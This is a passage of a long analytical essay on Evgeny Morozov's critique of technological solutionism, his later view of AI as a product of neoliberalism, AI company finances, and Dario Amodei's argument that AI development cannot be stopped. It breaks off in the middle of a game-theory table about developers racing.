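Morozov's account of BinCam is about half right. The points did encourage thoughtless play in the few people who cared about them. But the camera made others think, and they noticed the overflowing containers and missing compost bins that a solutionist device is supposed to hide. The next round of design did not address these causes. The first study had found a shortage of containers, and the team responded with challenges, badges and a character called the BinMan who posted recycling tips. Computer scientists do not set collection schedules, but the team had collaborated on the first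 study with the university's waste manager, who did have some say over bins.

### Friction worth keeping

Morozov's second claim is harder than his first to address by designing a better bin. He argues that inefficiency, ambiguity and opacity are often "virtues in disguise", and that removing them can destroy something people need even when the technology works perfectly.

The easiest cases come from politics. A legislature with two chambers passes laws more slowly than one with a single chamber, and Howard observes that such delays look more like features than bugs to anyone who designs governments. A vague clause may be the only one that two hostile parties can both vote for. Negotiators who bargain in private can try out a concession without their supporters immediately punishing them for it.

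The introduction uses teaching as its example. Coursera, a company that offers online courses to very large classes, had students grade one another and averaged the marks of five random peers. Adam Falk, the president of Williams College in Massachusetts, objected that this was no substitute for a professor's detailed response. He cited research at Williams which found that personal contact with professors predicted students' intellectual success better than their grades or choice of subject did. Falk had an interest in this argument, since Williams charges a high price for that contact. But if the research is correct, the slow and expensive hours in a professor's office are a large part of what students come for.

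*The Imperfectionist*, Christine Rosen's review of the book in The New Atlantis, discusses a smaller case. Santa Monica, California, installed parking meters with sensors that erase any unused time when a car leaves, so the next driver can no longer use it for free, as the old meters allowed. Morozov would let the departing driver choose whether the spare minutes go to the next driver or to the city. He might also show drivers what sort of cars use the area, so that they would think about who pays for parking. Rosen doubts that reflecting at a parking meter will lead people to reflect on anything else, and her doubt seems reasonable. Morozov may still be right that, by installing the new meters, the city settled a question about generosity and public revenue that nobody had noticed.

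Some friction does nothing but harm. Long forms, for example, keep poor people from claiming money they are legally entitled to. Morozov offers no general rule for telling harmful friction from useful friction, and he does not think there could be one. He told Schüll that the right questions depend on the domain, and that "you can't deduce it from general principles". A critic therefore has to find out what a slow or obscure procedure does for its users beyond its official purpose, and whether they would miss it.

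Morozov's argument against solutionism has a mixed set of forerunners. Jane Jacobs defended the untidy life of city streets against planners, Ivan Illich attacked professional schooling and medicine, James Scott described how states force people into categories that officials can read, and Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never know enough. Morozov remarks that some of these would make "a rather rowdy dinner party". They all argue that planners understand a practice less well than the people engaged in it.

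However, Slee points out that Steven Johnson, one of the writers Morozov attacks, also appeals to Jacobs, though Slee thinks Morozov reads her better. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, used her against Morozov in the *Washington Post* in April 2013. Wu wrote that the Internet's protocols, unlike the telephone company's "perfect" network, accepted some inefficiency so that applications and firms could come and go. On this argument, anyone who admires Jacobs's streets should also admire the Internet. Wu is right about the protocols, but his argument doesn't apply to the companies that have since built on them, which run orderly private systems and decide who may trade there.

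### Perversity, futility and jeopardy

Morozov acknowledged that an argument for leaving imperfect things alone would sound conservative. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman had sorted two centuries of opposition to the French Revolution, the widening of the vote and the welfare state into three kinds of argument. The perversity argument is that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve, the futility argument is that it will change nothing, and the jeopardy argument is that it will endanger an earlier achievement. Morozov admits that he uses all three.

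Morozov makes a futility argument against Zuckerman, that strangers on Facebook will not cure indifference. His complaint about online courses is a jeopardy argument. He writes that cheap mass courses and small classes could coexist in an ideal world, but administrators watch their costs, and whatever produces "the most graduates per dollar spent" will probably win. He makes a perversity argument when a fix damages the motive it relies on, as when someone who recycles for points stops recycling once the points stop.

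Morozov says he differs from Hirschman's reactionaries because he does not advocate inaction or deny that most of the problems are serious. But he argues that the urgency of a problem "does not automatically confer legitimacy" on whatever clean new device someone proposes for it. He told Schüll that he does not object to variety among apps that help people stop smoking, for example, but he does object when apps that regulate users replace laws that regulate industries. He uses the three arguments to make room for a larger reform than the app offers, while a reactionary in Hirschman's sense uses them to protect existing arrangements.

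This distinction is fair, but it describes his intentions, and anyone can use the arguments. An expensive university can use Falk's reasoning to defend its fees as easily as a socialist can use it to defend public education. Hirschman did not hold that such arguments are always false. They deserve suspicion when a critic brings them against every reform and never checks them, and each can be checked. On BinCam, the futility argument has some support, since attitudes did not change and most people gradually disengaged. The trials don't support the perversity argument, because neither followed the students after the bins had gone. The jeopardy argument about online courses was a prediction, and it has mostly not come true. San José State University in California tried for-credit courses with the company Udacity in 2013 and suspended them that summer, after more than half the students failed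 their final exams. Small classes survived partly because the cheap alternative was not good enough to threaten them. His worry would have been more serious if the online courses had worked better.

### Devices that make people think

Towards the end of the book, Morozov turns to appliances that behave badly on purpose as an alternative to both the scoreboard and inaction. The best known is a radio by Swedish designers whose sound gets worse as the household uses more electricity. A review on the blog Bat, Bean, Beam (2013) describes others, including a lamp that dims unless somebody revives it, an extension cord that writhes as if in pain when gadgets plugged into it are on standby, and a device that gives house plants a fatal dose of vinegar if the household's energy use goes over a limit. These appliances remind their owners that power stations exist, whereas ordinary energy-saving gadgets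 work quietly so that their owners can forget about them.

Morozov, speaking to Schüll, contrasted such devices with the "nudges" of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who would put vegetables where diners reach first so that they eat less meat. Sunstein has already picked the outcome, whereas an erratic radio, Morozov says, gets people to think about the system "without pushing you toward one solution or another". He credits Fat World, a video game that shows players the economic and political conditions behind their diets, with the same effect.

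The reviewers were not persuaded. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, wrote that the radio's purpose, making people aware of their energy use at home, "sounds like solutionism to me" (Castro (2013), in *Evgeny Morozov is Not Impressed*). Rosen could not see how such tweaks would improve on Sunstein's nudges. Morozov partly conceded the point to Schüll, calling the appliances "solutionist in the sense that" they shake up a person's habits of thought.

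Castro and Rosen have the stronger argument. The radio's designers decided in advance that household electricity use was the problem, a sensor measures it, and the owner gets clear sound back by using less. Killing a plant is also a harsher penalty than losing a gold bar. Morozov's distinction still holds in part, because the radio does not rank its owner against the neighbours or tell anyone what to switch off, and the owner could just as well conclude that the power company should build wind farms. BinCam's click also prompted thought in the students who started reading labels. The contrast between thoughtful and thoughtless devices is therefore useful, but a single device can be both, and a designer cannot know beforehand which parts of it people will think about.

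Wu objected more broadly that the appliances were "pretty thin stuff" as a programme for technology, and saw in them an intellectual's fantasy that constant deliberation about everything would improve the world. Morozov's own behaviour supports Wu. Morozov locked his Internet cable in a timed safe, which he said saved him the effort of refusing himself every half hour. "Why should I have an internal battle with myself?" he asked. That is the standard argument for a nudge, and a good one. People have limited attention, and if they had to deliberate over every lamp, they would have less of it for the laws on energy companies, which Morozov thinks matter more.

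### Fairness to people, and evidence about them

Wu's harshest charge was that Morozov bullies people. One of his examples was Morozov's treatment of Kelly, who thinks people should listen to technology. Morozov had written, "The Nazis heard the voice of technology", and Wu took this as accusing Kelly of sharing the Nazis' views. The sentence reads more like an attempt to reduce Kelly's idea to absurdity. The argument has some force, since anyone who thinks that technology gives advice must say what to do when the advice is murderous, but it is a gratuitous way to make the point about a man who admires the Amish. Wu also objected to Morozov's treatment of Nicholas Carr, a critic of Silicon Valley and a natural ally. He accused Morozov of taking ideas from Lawrence Lessig and Jonathan Zittrain, both legal scholars of the Internet, while attacking them. Lessig had argued in the 1990s that software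 regulates behaviour much as law does, but without public debate.

Wu was not a neutral judge, because the book labels him an Internet-centrist too, but reviewers with less at stake had similar complaints. Bookforum's *There is no such thing as "the Internet"* describes Morozov as debunking the shallow myths well but flailing at more careful writers such as Lessig and Zittrain. Rosen enjoyed the book but thought it unfairly treated Carr like the people Carr was criticising.

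Morozov defended his manner as a chosen role, saying "We've got too many priests and not enough jesters," according to *Evgeny vs. the internet*, a profile in the Columbia Journalism Review. Joshua Cohen, the philosopher who had brought him to Stanford on a fellowship, told the magazine that this explanation was "bullshit". Nieman Reports' *Tech Criticism and Its Discontents* argues that such tactics cloud the argument and give their targets an excuse to ignore it. None of this shows whether solutionism exists. Wu's point about borrowing does affect how much of the book is new, and Morozov had conceded in the introduction that the pitfalls he describes are old.

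The objection about evidence is more damaging. *Toward a Complex, Realistic, and Moral Tech Criticism* (2013), Alexis Madrigal's review for *The Atlantic*, called the book "a brilliant, confounding work of creative destruction". But Nieman Reports quotes Madrigal's complaint that Morozov lacks "a functioning account" of how people use self-tracking tools. The complaint concerns the chapter on the Quantified Self, a loose movement of people who record data such as their sleep, diet and moods. Morozov relied on its leaders' manifestos and on press reports, picked out striking cases, and inferred from them what the trackers believed.

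Schüll could test this because she had been spending time with the trackers. She told him that they mostly began from the premise that people are fallible and inconsistent, and that their experiments were reflective and often playful. At their meetings, members tell stories about what they did and did not learn from their numbers. To her they sounded like the radical self-doubters whom Morozov calls for in the book's last paragraph. He replied that he would not spend time with them: "I can't stand them!" He then granted that judging the movement by its manifestos was perhaps unfair, and that with more time he would have a subtler account. He said someone else would have to do the close empirical studies that the book recommends, because a book full of them would have been narrower and lost its readers.

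That answer is honest, but it concedes a lot. Manifestos can show what an ideology claims, but they are no evidence for Morozov's claims about users, such as that they come to respect numbers too much and forget other ways of telling their story. Howard similarly complains that Morozov seldom interviews the people he attacks, so that those who know them sometimes cannot recognise them in his pages. Brabazon (2013), reviewing *To Save Everything, Click Here* for *Times Higher Education*, found that stories replaced argument in the early chapters, though she thought the book improved greatly later. The Wilson Quarterly also noted the selectivity but excused it because public debate was so lopsided in favour of technology. That might excuse a newspaper column, but readers who want to know what self-tracking does to people still need work like Schüll's.

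Morozov's second defence is stronger. Whatever individual trackers gain from their numbers, he told her, health care providers, governments and the food industry can use the same numbers to shift responsibility onto the individual. This claim is about institutions, so evidence that trackers are thoughtful people does not refute it. To support it, he would need evidence of what health care providers and governments did, and he mostly does not supply that either.

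### When a fix is simply a good fix

Castro mainly complained that Morozov gives no convincing reason to leave social problems unsolved. Part of this rests on a misreading. Castro defines solutionism as the belief that the world needs fixing, and Morozov believes that too. The rest deserves an answer, because refusing a useful tool harms the people it would have helped. As Castro says, efficiency lets people get more while working less. Every device leaves something out, so a critic who looks only for omissions will always find one.

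Castro also said that Morozov ignored a movement in computing that tries to build people's values into technology. The BinCam team did this on a small scale by placing the bins only in shared houses, so that nobody could tell whose rubbish was whose, and letting participants delete pictures. Morozov's answer, which he gave to Schüll when discussing the ethics of algorithms, is that people doing this work ask how to build a thing well but not whether to build it at all. The two men are discussing different stages of the same work, and a designer can be conscientious about how to build something after rushing the decision to build it.

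Evidence can refute parts of a charge of solutionism. The word names an attitude, which is neither true nor false, but someone who calls a particular scheme solutionist also claims that its makers settled on a description of the problem without considering others, that the quantity they measure can improve while the thing people care about does not, and that important causes lie outside the measurement. Any of these claims can turn out to be wrong. For example, the designers' notes might show that they considered several descriptions, or a careful trial might find that the score tracks the goal.

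The weak point in Morozov's argument is his remark that a solved problem has become "something else entirely". It lets a critic fault any outcome, because a tool that fails was a naive fix and a tool that succeeds solved the wrong problem. Agreeing on a test beforehand would prevent this. Before BinCam went into the kitchens, its designers and critics could have agreed to judge it by the weight of each household's waste that the city actually recycled, and to accept the result whether it was good or bad.

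Iodised salt is a technological fix in Weinberg's sense, but it is hard to find solutionism in it. In the 1920s, health authorities in Switzerland and Michigan began promoting salt with a little added iodine because iodine deficiency was causing goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland, in large numbers of schoolchildren. Families went on buying and eating salt as before, and goitre became rare. Nobody wanted goitre, doctors counted cases of the disease itself, and the salt corrected its main cause. No larger reform lost support as a result.

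Morozov need not object to iodised salt. He allows that digital technologies may be a perfect solution to some problems, and Rosen quotes him asking for a better way to compare technological fixes, in place of "the same tiring message that social fixes are always better". She also asked who would do the comparing, and on what grounds he would set limits, since he draws little on religion or on philosophical accounts of virtue. His answer was democratic politics, in which citizens argue over what the problem is. That works fairly well when the people affected want the same thing but have never been asked. Asking a homeless person, for example, would be enough to rule out Khanna's contact lenses. It helps less when the people affected disagree. A student with a job and two children may want a cheap degree more than hours in a professor's office, and if she says her problem is the price, it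 is not obvious that Falk's or Morozov's description should override hers.

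## How Morozov came to treat AI as a product of market ideology

In his 2013 book, Morozov described solutionism as a habit of mind. *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*, a scholarly account of the idea, describes it as an "aspirational mindset" that Silicon Valley entrepreneurs made prominent. On that view, a critic can help by arguing well. By 2023, when he turned to AI, Morozov no longer held that view and traced the enthusiasm for AI to neoliberalism, the political programme that treats markets as the best way to organise most of social life.

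### Giving up on technology criticism

Morozov announced the change in *The Taming of Tech Criticism* (2015), a book review in the American magazine *The Baffler*. The book was Nicholas Carr's *The Glass Cage*, which is about what people lose when they hand tasks over to machines. Carr begins with his memories of driving a Subaru with a manual gearbox and worries that self-driving cars will deprive people of a valuable skill. Morozov objected that Carr had compared self-driving cars only with ordinary ones. A country with good public transport needs fewer of both, and Morozov saw no evidence that passengers on Denmark's automated trains felt their brains going to waste.

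Carr wanted designers to build software that leaves users a little more to do. Morozov replied that many people rely on apps because they are short of time, and a less automated microwave doesn't help someone who would like to cook but can't spare an hour. The rich can manage without these tools. Critics who want everyone else to have the same choice would have to discuss wages and working hours, and Morozov thought that writers on technology usually didn't.

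He then applied the charge to himself. He wrote that technology critics assume things would improve if only companies and consumers knew better, and admitted that he had said so more than once. He now called technology criticism in America "an empty, vain, and inevitably conservative undertaking". For example, he had treated BinCam, a bin that photographs its contents, as a sign of confused ideas about technology. He now conceded that its existence proved no such confusion, since its inventors might simply have found a subsidy, say from the European Commission.

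Morozov's correction is right about BinCam, whose designers turned out to be fairly thoughtful, but it explains less than he suggests. University researchers do depend on grants, and a grant can explain how they could afford to put a camera in a bin. But the bin awarded gold bars because of the designers' ideas about habit and competition, which the grant doesn't explain.

In *Evgeny Morozov has a litmus test for technology critics*, Carr replied that Morozov now accepted only criticism that shared his ideology, and had never defined the "radical project of social transformation" that he required of it. The second complaint is fair. The New Atlantis asked whether every book had to pass a political test, and added that Carr's book could pass one anyway, because people who can't function without automation are in no position to resist the companies that supply it. That is a good answer to Morozov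 on his own terms, because the habits Carr studies affect people's ability to act politically.

### Public budgets and public imagination

Morozov began to add the political analysis missing from his earlier work in an October 2019 speech in Berlin, published by Eurozine as *Digital socialism*. He defined neoliberalism as an effort to stop any form of cooperation outside the market from growing large. In his example, a neoliberal public library would give readers Kindles from 25 competing companies and charge them by the word. He told his audience of social democrats that confusion about the technology industry was "the consequence and not the cause" of their problems, whereas his first two books had treated such confusion as a cause.

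The speech also contains his first economic argument about AI. He called it almost a classical public good, something a society needs to develop only once and can then share. Instead, he said, ten companies, five American and five Chinese, were each spending ten to twelve billion dollars a year to train their systems on the same tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. He put the waste at about ninety per cent. He did not explain the figure, but it follows if one firm could have done the work of all ten. It is better read as an upper limit, because nobody knew in 2019 which methods would succeed, and OpenAI, which did most to show that very large language models would, was far too small to be among his ten.

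In April 2020 he linked neoliberalism to solutionism in a *Guardian* essay on the apps that governments wanted to use against the coronavirus. Neoliberalism, he argued, had cut public budgets, and solutionism had narrowed the public's imagination. Each reinforced the other, because an understaffed health service needs something cheap, and people who have learned to expect an app for everything don't ask why it is understaffed.

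There is evidence for part of this. According to *There Is an App for That*, a group of public health specialists claimed that only contact-tracing apps could stop the virus once it was out of control, and richer countries adopted the idea at once. The apps used phones to record who had been near whom, so they could flag a ten-minute conversation between two people in masks but miss a sneeze in a supermarket queue. Years later, *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow*, a study of the Dutch app, still described the effectiveness of such apps as questionable.

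But England and Wales are an awkward case for Morozov. Chris Wymant, Luca Ferretti and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that the contact-tracing app there had prevented several hundred thousand infections in the last months of 2020. Ferretti was not a neutral judge, since he had led the group that first called for such apps, but nobody has shown that the app was useless. It also did not replace public spending, as Parliament had allocated £37 billion over two years to the testing and tracing programme that included it.

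*Corona solutionism misses the point* (2020), a reply on a critic's blog, objected that nobody expected Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg to end the pandemic, and that Morozov's worst examples came from authoritarian states and had more to do with control than with saving the world. It treated the contact-tracing system built jointly by Apple and Google as a different matter, a privately owned public utility that governments might eventually regulate as one. That system is a better example of the market's power. Britain's health service designed an app that collected contacts centrally, found that it worked badly on iPhones, and in June 2020 abandoned it for the Apple and Google system. Voters had no say in what the two companies decided, though the decision may have protected people's privacy.

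### What AGI-ism asserts

Morozov extended the argument to AI in *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an essay for the *New York Times*. A month earlier, more than 350 executives and researchers had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Morozov thought they were worrying about the wrong thing. He attributed both the fear and the hope about AI to an ideology he called AGI-ism, whose believers see AGI as inevitable and, once made safe, as good for everyone. He quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that AGI "is probably necessary for humanity to survive".

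Morozov calls AGI-ism the "bastard child" of neoliberalism and links it to Margaret Thatcher's slogan that there is no alternative to the market. He thinks it repeats three of neoliberalism's biases, so even a perfectly obedient AGI would make public life worse.

The market bias is the belief that private companies do things better than public bodies. Hospitals, police forces and the Pentagon already depend on Silicon Valley, and Morozov expects AGI to deepen that dependence because its sellers promise it will do everything. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wrote that AI "is owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". Morozov answers that corporations own most modern technologies and will be the ones to profit from AI.

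Morozov uses "adaptation bias" to mean the preference for helping people cope with bad conditions over changing the conditions. He describes a 2017 venture in Chicago that rewarded passengers on a subway line for avoiding the busiest hours, which he took as a way of getting them used to a decaying system. He saw the same bias in Altman's wish to release AI early so that institutions would have time to adapt. Morozov asks why institutions should only adapt, and why they can't have their own plans for improving human intelligence.

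The Chicago case is weak evidence of the bias Morozov describes. In January 2017 the city had secured about a billion federal dollars towards rebuilding part of that same line, so it was changing the conditions while helping people cope with them. He would need to find a city that dropped its repairs because it had the rewards.

The efficiency bias puts efficiency ahead of justice and other social aims. Morozov blames a 1960 article by the economist Ronald Coase, *The Problem of Social Cost*, for teaching that a polluting factory and its victims should bargain in private and stay out of court. He thinks governments took the same approach to climate change, with credits that let the worst polluters carry on. This is unfair to Coase, who argued that private bargains would work if bargaining cost nothing, but that because it does cost something, how the law allocates rights matters a great deal.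 The complaint about credits is also too strong. By 2023, emissions from plants in the European Union's trading scheme had fallen by almost half since 2005, although the scheme was only one of the reasons.

Morozov is more convincing about universities, hospitals and newspapers. They do some things that lose money, such as teaching Renaissance history to a handful of students or reporting on corruption in a distant country for very few readers. They don't promote this work in their annual reports. He argues that a system that learned what a university is for from such reports would "fix" it as a ruthless consultant would, by closing the class.

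He ends by arguing instead that intelligence depends on institutions as well as on what happens inside individual heads. It is easier, he says, to be clever on a fellowship at the Library of Congress than while working several jobs in a town with no bookshop. In 2023 he drew a practical conclusion from this idea, proposing that the government fund a "Manhattan Project" for culture and education in place of the one others had proposed for AI safety. In 2024 he developed the idea further with what he calls ecological reason.

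### Whether neoliberalism is the right culprit

The three biases show that AGI-ism resembles neoliberalism but not that it descends from it, and some of the history suggests other origins. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit because they did not trust companies answerable to shareholders to develop AGI. Several company leaders called for a slower pace in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they think the pace is beyond anyone's control.

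Governments are a larger difficulty for the view that AI is a product of market ideology. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes the US government under both Biden and Trump as the "chief enabler" of the race to AGI, using investment, executive authority and a refusal to regulate to push American firms ahead. This is industrial policy, which neoliberals are supposed to dislike. A year before the *New York Times* essay, Morozov had complained that other writers on the left ignored the American state's part in the rise of Silicon Valley, but in the essay the state appears mostly as a customer.

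In *New York Times Demands Caricatures in Talking About AI* (2023), CEPR, a Washington think tank also critical of free-market economics, makes a related objection from the left. It says that Morozov treats the market and the government as alternatives, although government always writes the rules under which private firms operate, beginning with the patents and copyrights it grants them. Those rules could be very different. The same objection applies to Kevin Kelly's comparison of technology to a market. Morozov would probably agree with CEPR, since his own proposals require governments to act. But the objection means that the phrase "neoliberalism by other means" doesn't identify which rule to change.

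He later narrowed the claim to what investors say in public, which is easier to support than a claim about where the whole AGI project comes from. In a *Boston Review* essay, which Conffab's *Can AI Break Out of Panglossian Neoliberalism?* quotes, he coined "Panglossian neoliberalism" for the view that we already live in the best of all possible worlds and that only the market can provide its technology. The name comes from Dr Pangloss, the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. The term fits Andreessen, who wrote in a manifesto that free markets are "the most effective way to organize a technological economy".

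In a 2015 self-criticism, Morozov warned that a skilled critic could explain virtually anything by assuming that somebody, somewhere, had confused ideas about technology. A critic who blames neoliberalism instead can explain just as much with just as little checking. The prediction about prices is the part of his 2023 argument that readers can check.

### Uber and the price of AI

Uber courted cities with cheap rides and presented itself as a replacement for public transport. Investors covered its losses because they expected driverless cars to make the rides profitable. The cars did not arrive in time, investors wanted returns, and Uber raised its prices. Morozov expected AGI companies to follow the same course, starting with a "charm offensive" of subsidised services and moving to an "ugly retrenchment" in which the users and public agencies that had come to depend on them would pay. He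 cited an estimate that ChatGPT cost $700,000 a day to run.

The comparison exaggerates what happened to Uber's public customers. The press report Morozov links to concerns Innisfil, an Ontario town with no buses of its own that began paying part of its residents' Uber fares in 2017. In 2019 the town itself raised the fares and capped the number of trips, because heavy use had pushed the bill over budget. That is a real problem for a town, and one that ordinary buses avoid, since an extra passenger on a half-empty bus costs almost nothing. But the overrun came from the service's popularity, and no resident lost a bus service. Uber made its first annual operating profit in 2023, the year of Morozov's essay.

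AI companies did begin as he described. Press reports put OpenAI's operating loss for the first half of 2025 at $7.8 billion, on revenue of $4.3 billion. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its accounts in the autumn of 2026 when it applied to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) collects press coverage that puts the company's operating loss for the first half of 2025 at $2.1 billion, on revenue of $1.2 billion. Uber lost about 27 cents for every dollar it took in during 2018.

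A year later Anthropic's position had changed. In the first nine months of 2026 it took in about $33 billion and had an operating loss of $1.3 billion, about four cents per dollar of revenue. The $104 billion net loss in the headlines was mostly an accounting entry for notes that holders can convert into shares. Anthropic's operations made $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on computing power bought at high short-term rates. The loss also included $2 billion in charges for matching employees' gifts to charity, without which the quarter would have shown a profit.

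The retrenchment has not arrived either, at least in prices. Anthropic told investors that discounts and price cuts on new models had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Prices have been falling for as long as Morozov has been writing about AI. In March 2023, OpenAI charged $30 for a million tokens of input to GPT-4 (a token is a fragment of text about as long as a short word). By late 2024, it charged $2.50 for the same amount with a newer and better model. Uber never offered comparable price cuts, because the cost of a driver's time doesn't fall each year.

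How customers pay is one of two things that could still make Morozov right. Most of Anthropic's revenue already comes from metered use, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), and an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* expects subscriptions to disappear. The analyst also notes that people now use more tokens on each task, so a customer's bill can rise while the price of a token falls. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* says that some use is still subsidised and that the company has already limited how much its subscribers get. A school that budgets for a flat monthly fee and is later charged by use will have experienced the retrenchment.

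The other is the size of Anthropic's spending commitments, which total about $895 billion, mostly for computing. That is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The company can manage this if its sales keep doubling, but if they stall, it will need higher prices or a rescue. Uber's passengers ended up paying more in the same situation.

An institution that depends on AI can change supplier more easily than a town can buy back its buses, because there are several sellers, as well as models that anyone can download and run. But it can't quickly replace staff it has dismissed. A welfare office that has let its caseworkers go will pay whatever the cheapest seller asks, and in this respect the comparison with public transport holds.

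### Capitalists or feudal lords

Some writers on the left go further than Morozov and argue that the technology companies are no longer capitalist. On this "techno-feudal" view, they resemble medieval lords, who took rent from people with nowhere else to go. Morozov rejected the view in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022). He argues that the owner of a waterfall can charge a mill for its power without doing any work, but Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.6 billion on research and development in 2017 and $27.5 billion in 2020, and Amazon employed more than a million people. Google uses costly machinery to make a product, the page of search results, as any capitalist manufacturer does. He adds that a theory of weak states ruled by private lords obscures how much the American state did to build up these firms through military spending and surveillance. Calling the present feudal also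 makes capitalism look better than it is, since people may conclude that a return to proper capitalism would put things right. Morozov explains these companies by competition, investment and the state, all older than the computer, and does not think data or networks have created a new kind of society.

The French economist Cédric Durand, whose book Morozov was criticising, called the critique "salutary" in his first reply, *Scouting capital's frontiers* (Durand, 2022), but kept his position. Morozov returned to the subject in *Le Monde diplomatique* in August 2025, citing the AI boom as evidence. Four American companies planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure that year and were fighting a price war. In *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?*, Durand (2025) answers that feudal lords also competed, by building bigger fortifications. He says that if the technology firms were doing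 what capitalists do best, the rest of the economy would benefit, yet private investment in Europe and the United States collapsed after 2008 and had not recovered. He denies that his theory is determinist, since China regulates its technology firms heavily and seems to be taking a different path.

Anthropic's accounts support Morozov's view of how the firms behave, because a company living comfortably off rents would not cut its prices and then lose money buying computers in a hurry. The accounts can't answer Durand's question about the wider economy, which requires figures for all the companies that pay for AI as well as those that sell it.

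### Who sells it and what it can do

Morozov's argument about AI helps to explain how ownership affects the technology. AI companies work hardest on the skills that customers pay for, so ownership affects what they train their systems to do, as well as who can afford the result. But it is not evidence about the limits of the systems. Similarly, a drug company's profits help to explain which diseases it studies, what its drug costs, and why an outsider should check the trials, but they are not evidence of whether the drug works.

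In one passage, Morozov goes beyond this argument and makes a claim about how deeply AI can understand reality, which no fact about neoliberalism supports. He writes that earlier AI needed somebody like Newton to ask why apples fall, while the newer kind only uses observations of millions of apples to predict the next one. He calls the performance of services like ChatGPT "by design, a refusal to grasp reality at a deeper level".

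Morozov's argument has aged badly because he took the way the systems of 2023 learned for a permanent limit. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, and by late 2026 AI had proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A program that had learned only the surface of mathematical writing could produce pages that look like a proof, but not long arguments whose every step passes a computer's check. Developers had also stopped relying on prediction alone and were training their models by rewarding correct answers to problems.

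Morozov used Theranos, which sold a blood test that never worked, to argue that AGI "doesn't even have to exist" to lure institutions in. This comparison has also become weaker. Companies can still sell institutions promises they won't keep, but by 2026 buyers of AI were mostly paying for products that worked.

Morozov's worry about institutions still holds, though not for the reason he gave. He said that AI would still miss a hospital's mission because nobody puts it into numbers. But language models were trained on the Hippocratic oath and on doctors' complaints about hospital managers, and they can describe the mission about as well as most administrators. The danger lies in the instructions they are given. If a manager tells a system to cut costs, its knowledge of the oath won't stop it from cutting the emergency ward, and a more capable system will find more to cut. AI's achievements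 in mathematics don't weaken this part of the argument, and they make institutions more likely to depend on AI, because few come to rely on a tool that doesn't work.

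## The case that AI is unstoppable and the case that it is beneficial

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has defended a version of both claims about AI. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* said that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology was "fundamentally untenable". In September he called on the industry to slow down. His January argument is stronger than Kelly's because it depends mainly on what companies and governments want, and much less on technology's own tendencies.

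### Four supports for the inevitability claim

Amodei's main reason for thinking AI cannot be stopped is rivalry between companies and between countries. If one company declines to build powerful AI, he argues, others will build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian governments would carry on. He could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop when the prize is so large and nobody can enforce a promise. *Anthropic Says Leading AI Labs May Need to Hit the Brakes* (2026) reports that Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, saying that a meaningful slowdown would need several leading developers and governments to coordinate. A Fudan University summary of the case for a joint pause explains that a laboratory that halts alone falls behind its competitors and gains little safety.

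Money makes the rivals harder to restrain. Amodei imagines AI companies, chip makers and perhaps the firms that build on them taking in about $3 trillion a year. With so much at stake, he says, it is hard to get even the simplest measures through American politics. Policymakers had largely rejected the limits on chip exports and the modest regulation he had campaigned for. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that new technologies follow the money but concludes that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulations help determine which uses make money. The two positions are compatible, since the money Amodei describes could explain why legislators have done little even if, as Karpf argues, they could do a lot.

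Knowledge also spreads. Amodei says the formula for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges "spontaneously" from data and computing power, and he thinks somebody was probably bound to find it once people had invented the transistor. He means the scaling laws, the observation that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, and nobody can recall them once thousands of people have downloaded them.

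This may show less than it seems to, because followers can study the leaders' products and might go more slowly if they had to find the way themselves. Training a leading model also takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which few factories can make. Amodei relies on this in the same essay when he proposes to slow authoritarian states by a few years by denying them chips and the equipment to make them. He remarks in a footnote that export controls "appear to mostly just work". If they do, the right combination of data and computation does not come about by itself, and governments can obstruct it.

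The newest support is AI's growing role in its own development. By mid-2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, and Anthropic conceded that current models still struggle with higher-level judgement and with deciding which problems are worth solving. But Amodei had written in January that AI might be only one or two years away from building its next generation without human help.

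This supports claims about how fast AI will advance more than claims that it is bound to arrive. If each generation of AI helps to build the next one faster, a company that pauses for three months loses more ground than it used to, so rivalry gets worse. But the process runs in the data centres of a few companies, which can choose to slow it. Parekh (2026) reports that Anthropic has started to do so, with a 14-day wait before a new model may help to improve the next.

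### Racing in numbers

Whether rivalry makes AI unstoppable depends on what the rivals stand to gain and lose. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose between racing and restraint without knowing the other's choice. The table below shows invented payoffs, with A's first in each cell and B's second.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 30, 30 | 10, 40 |
| A races | 40, 10 | 20, 20 |

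If B holds back, A gets 40 by racing and 30 by holding back. If B races, A gets 20 by racing and 10 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so they both race and get 20 each when they could have had 30. Trust doesn't help, because A would gain by racing even if it were certain that B would hold back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now add an expected loss of 20 that falls on both developers if either of them races. It might stand for an accident that damages the whole industry, or for a public backlash that shuts both companies down. Taking 20 from every payoff in the three cells where somebody races gives a different game:

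| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
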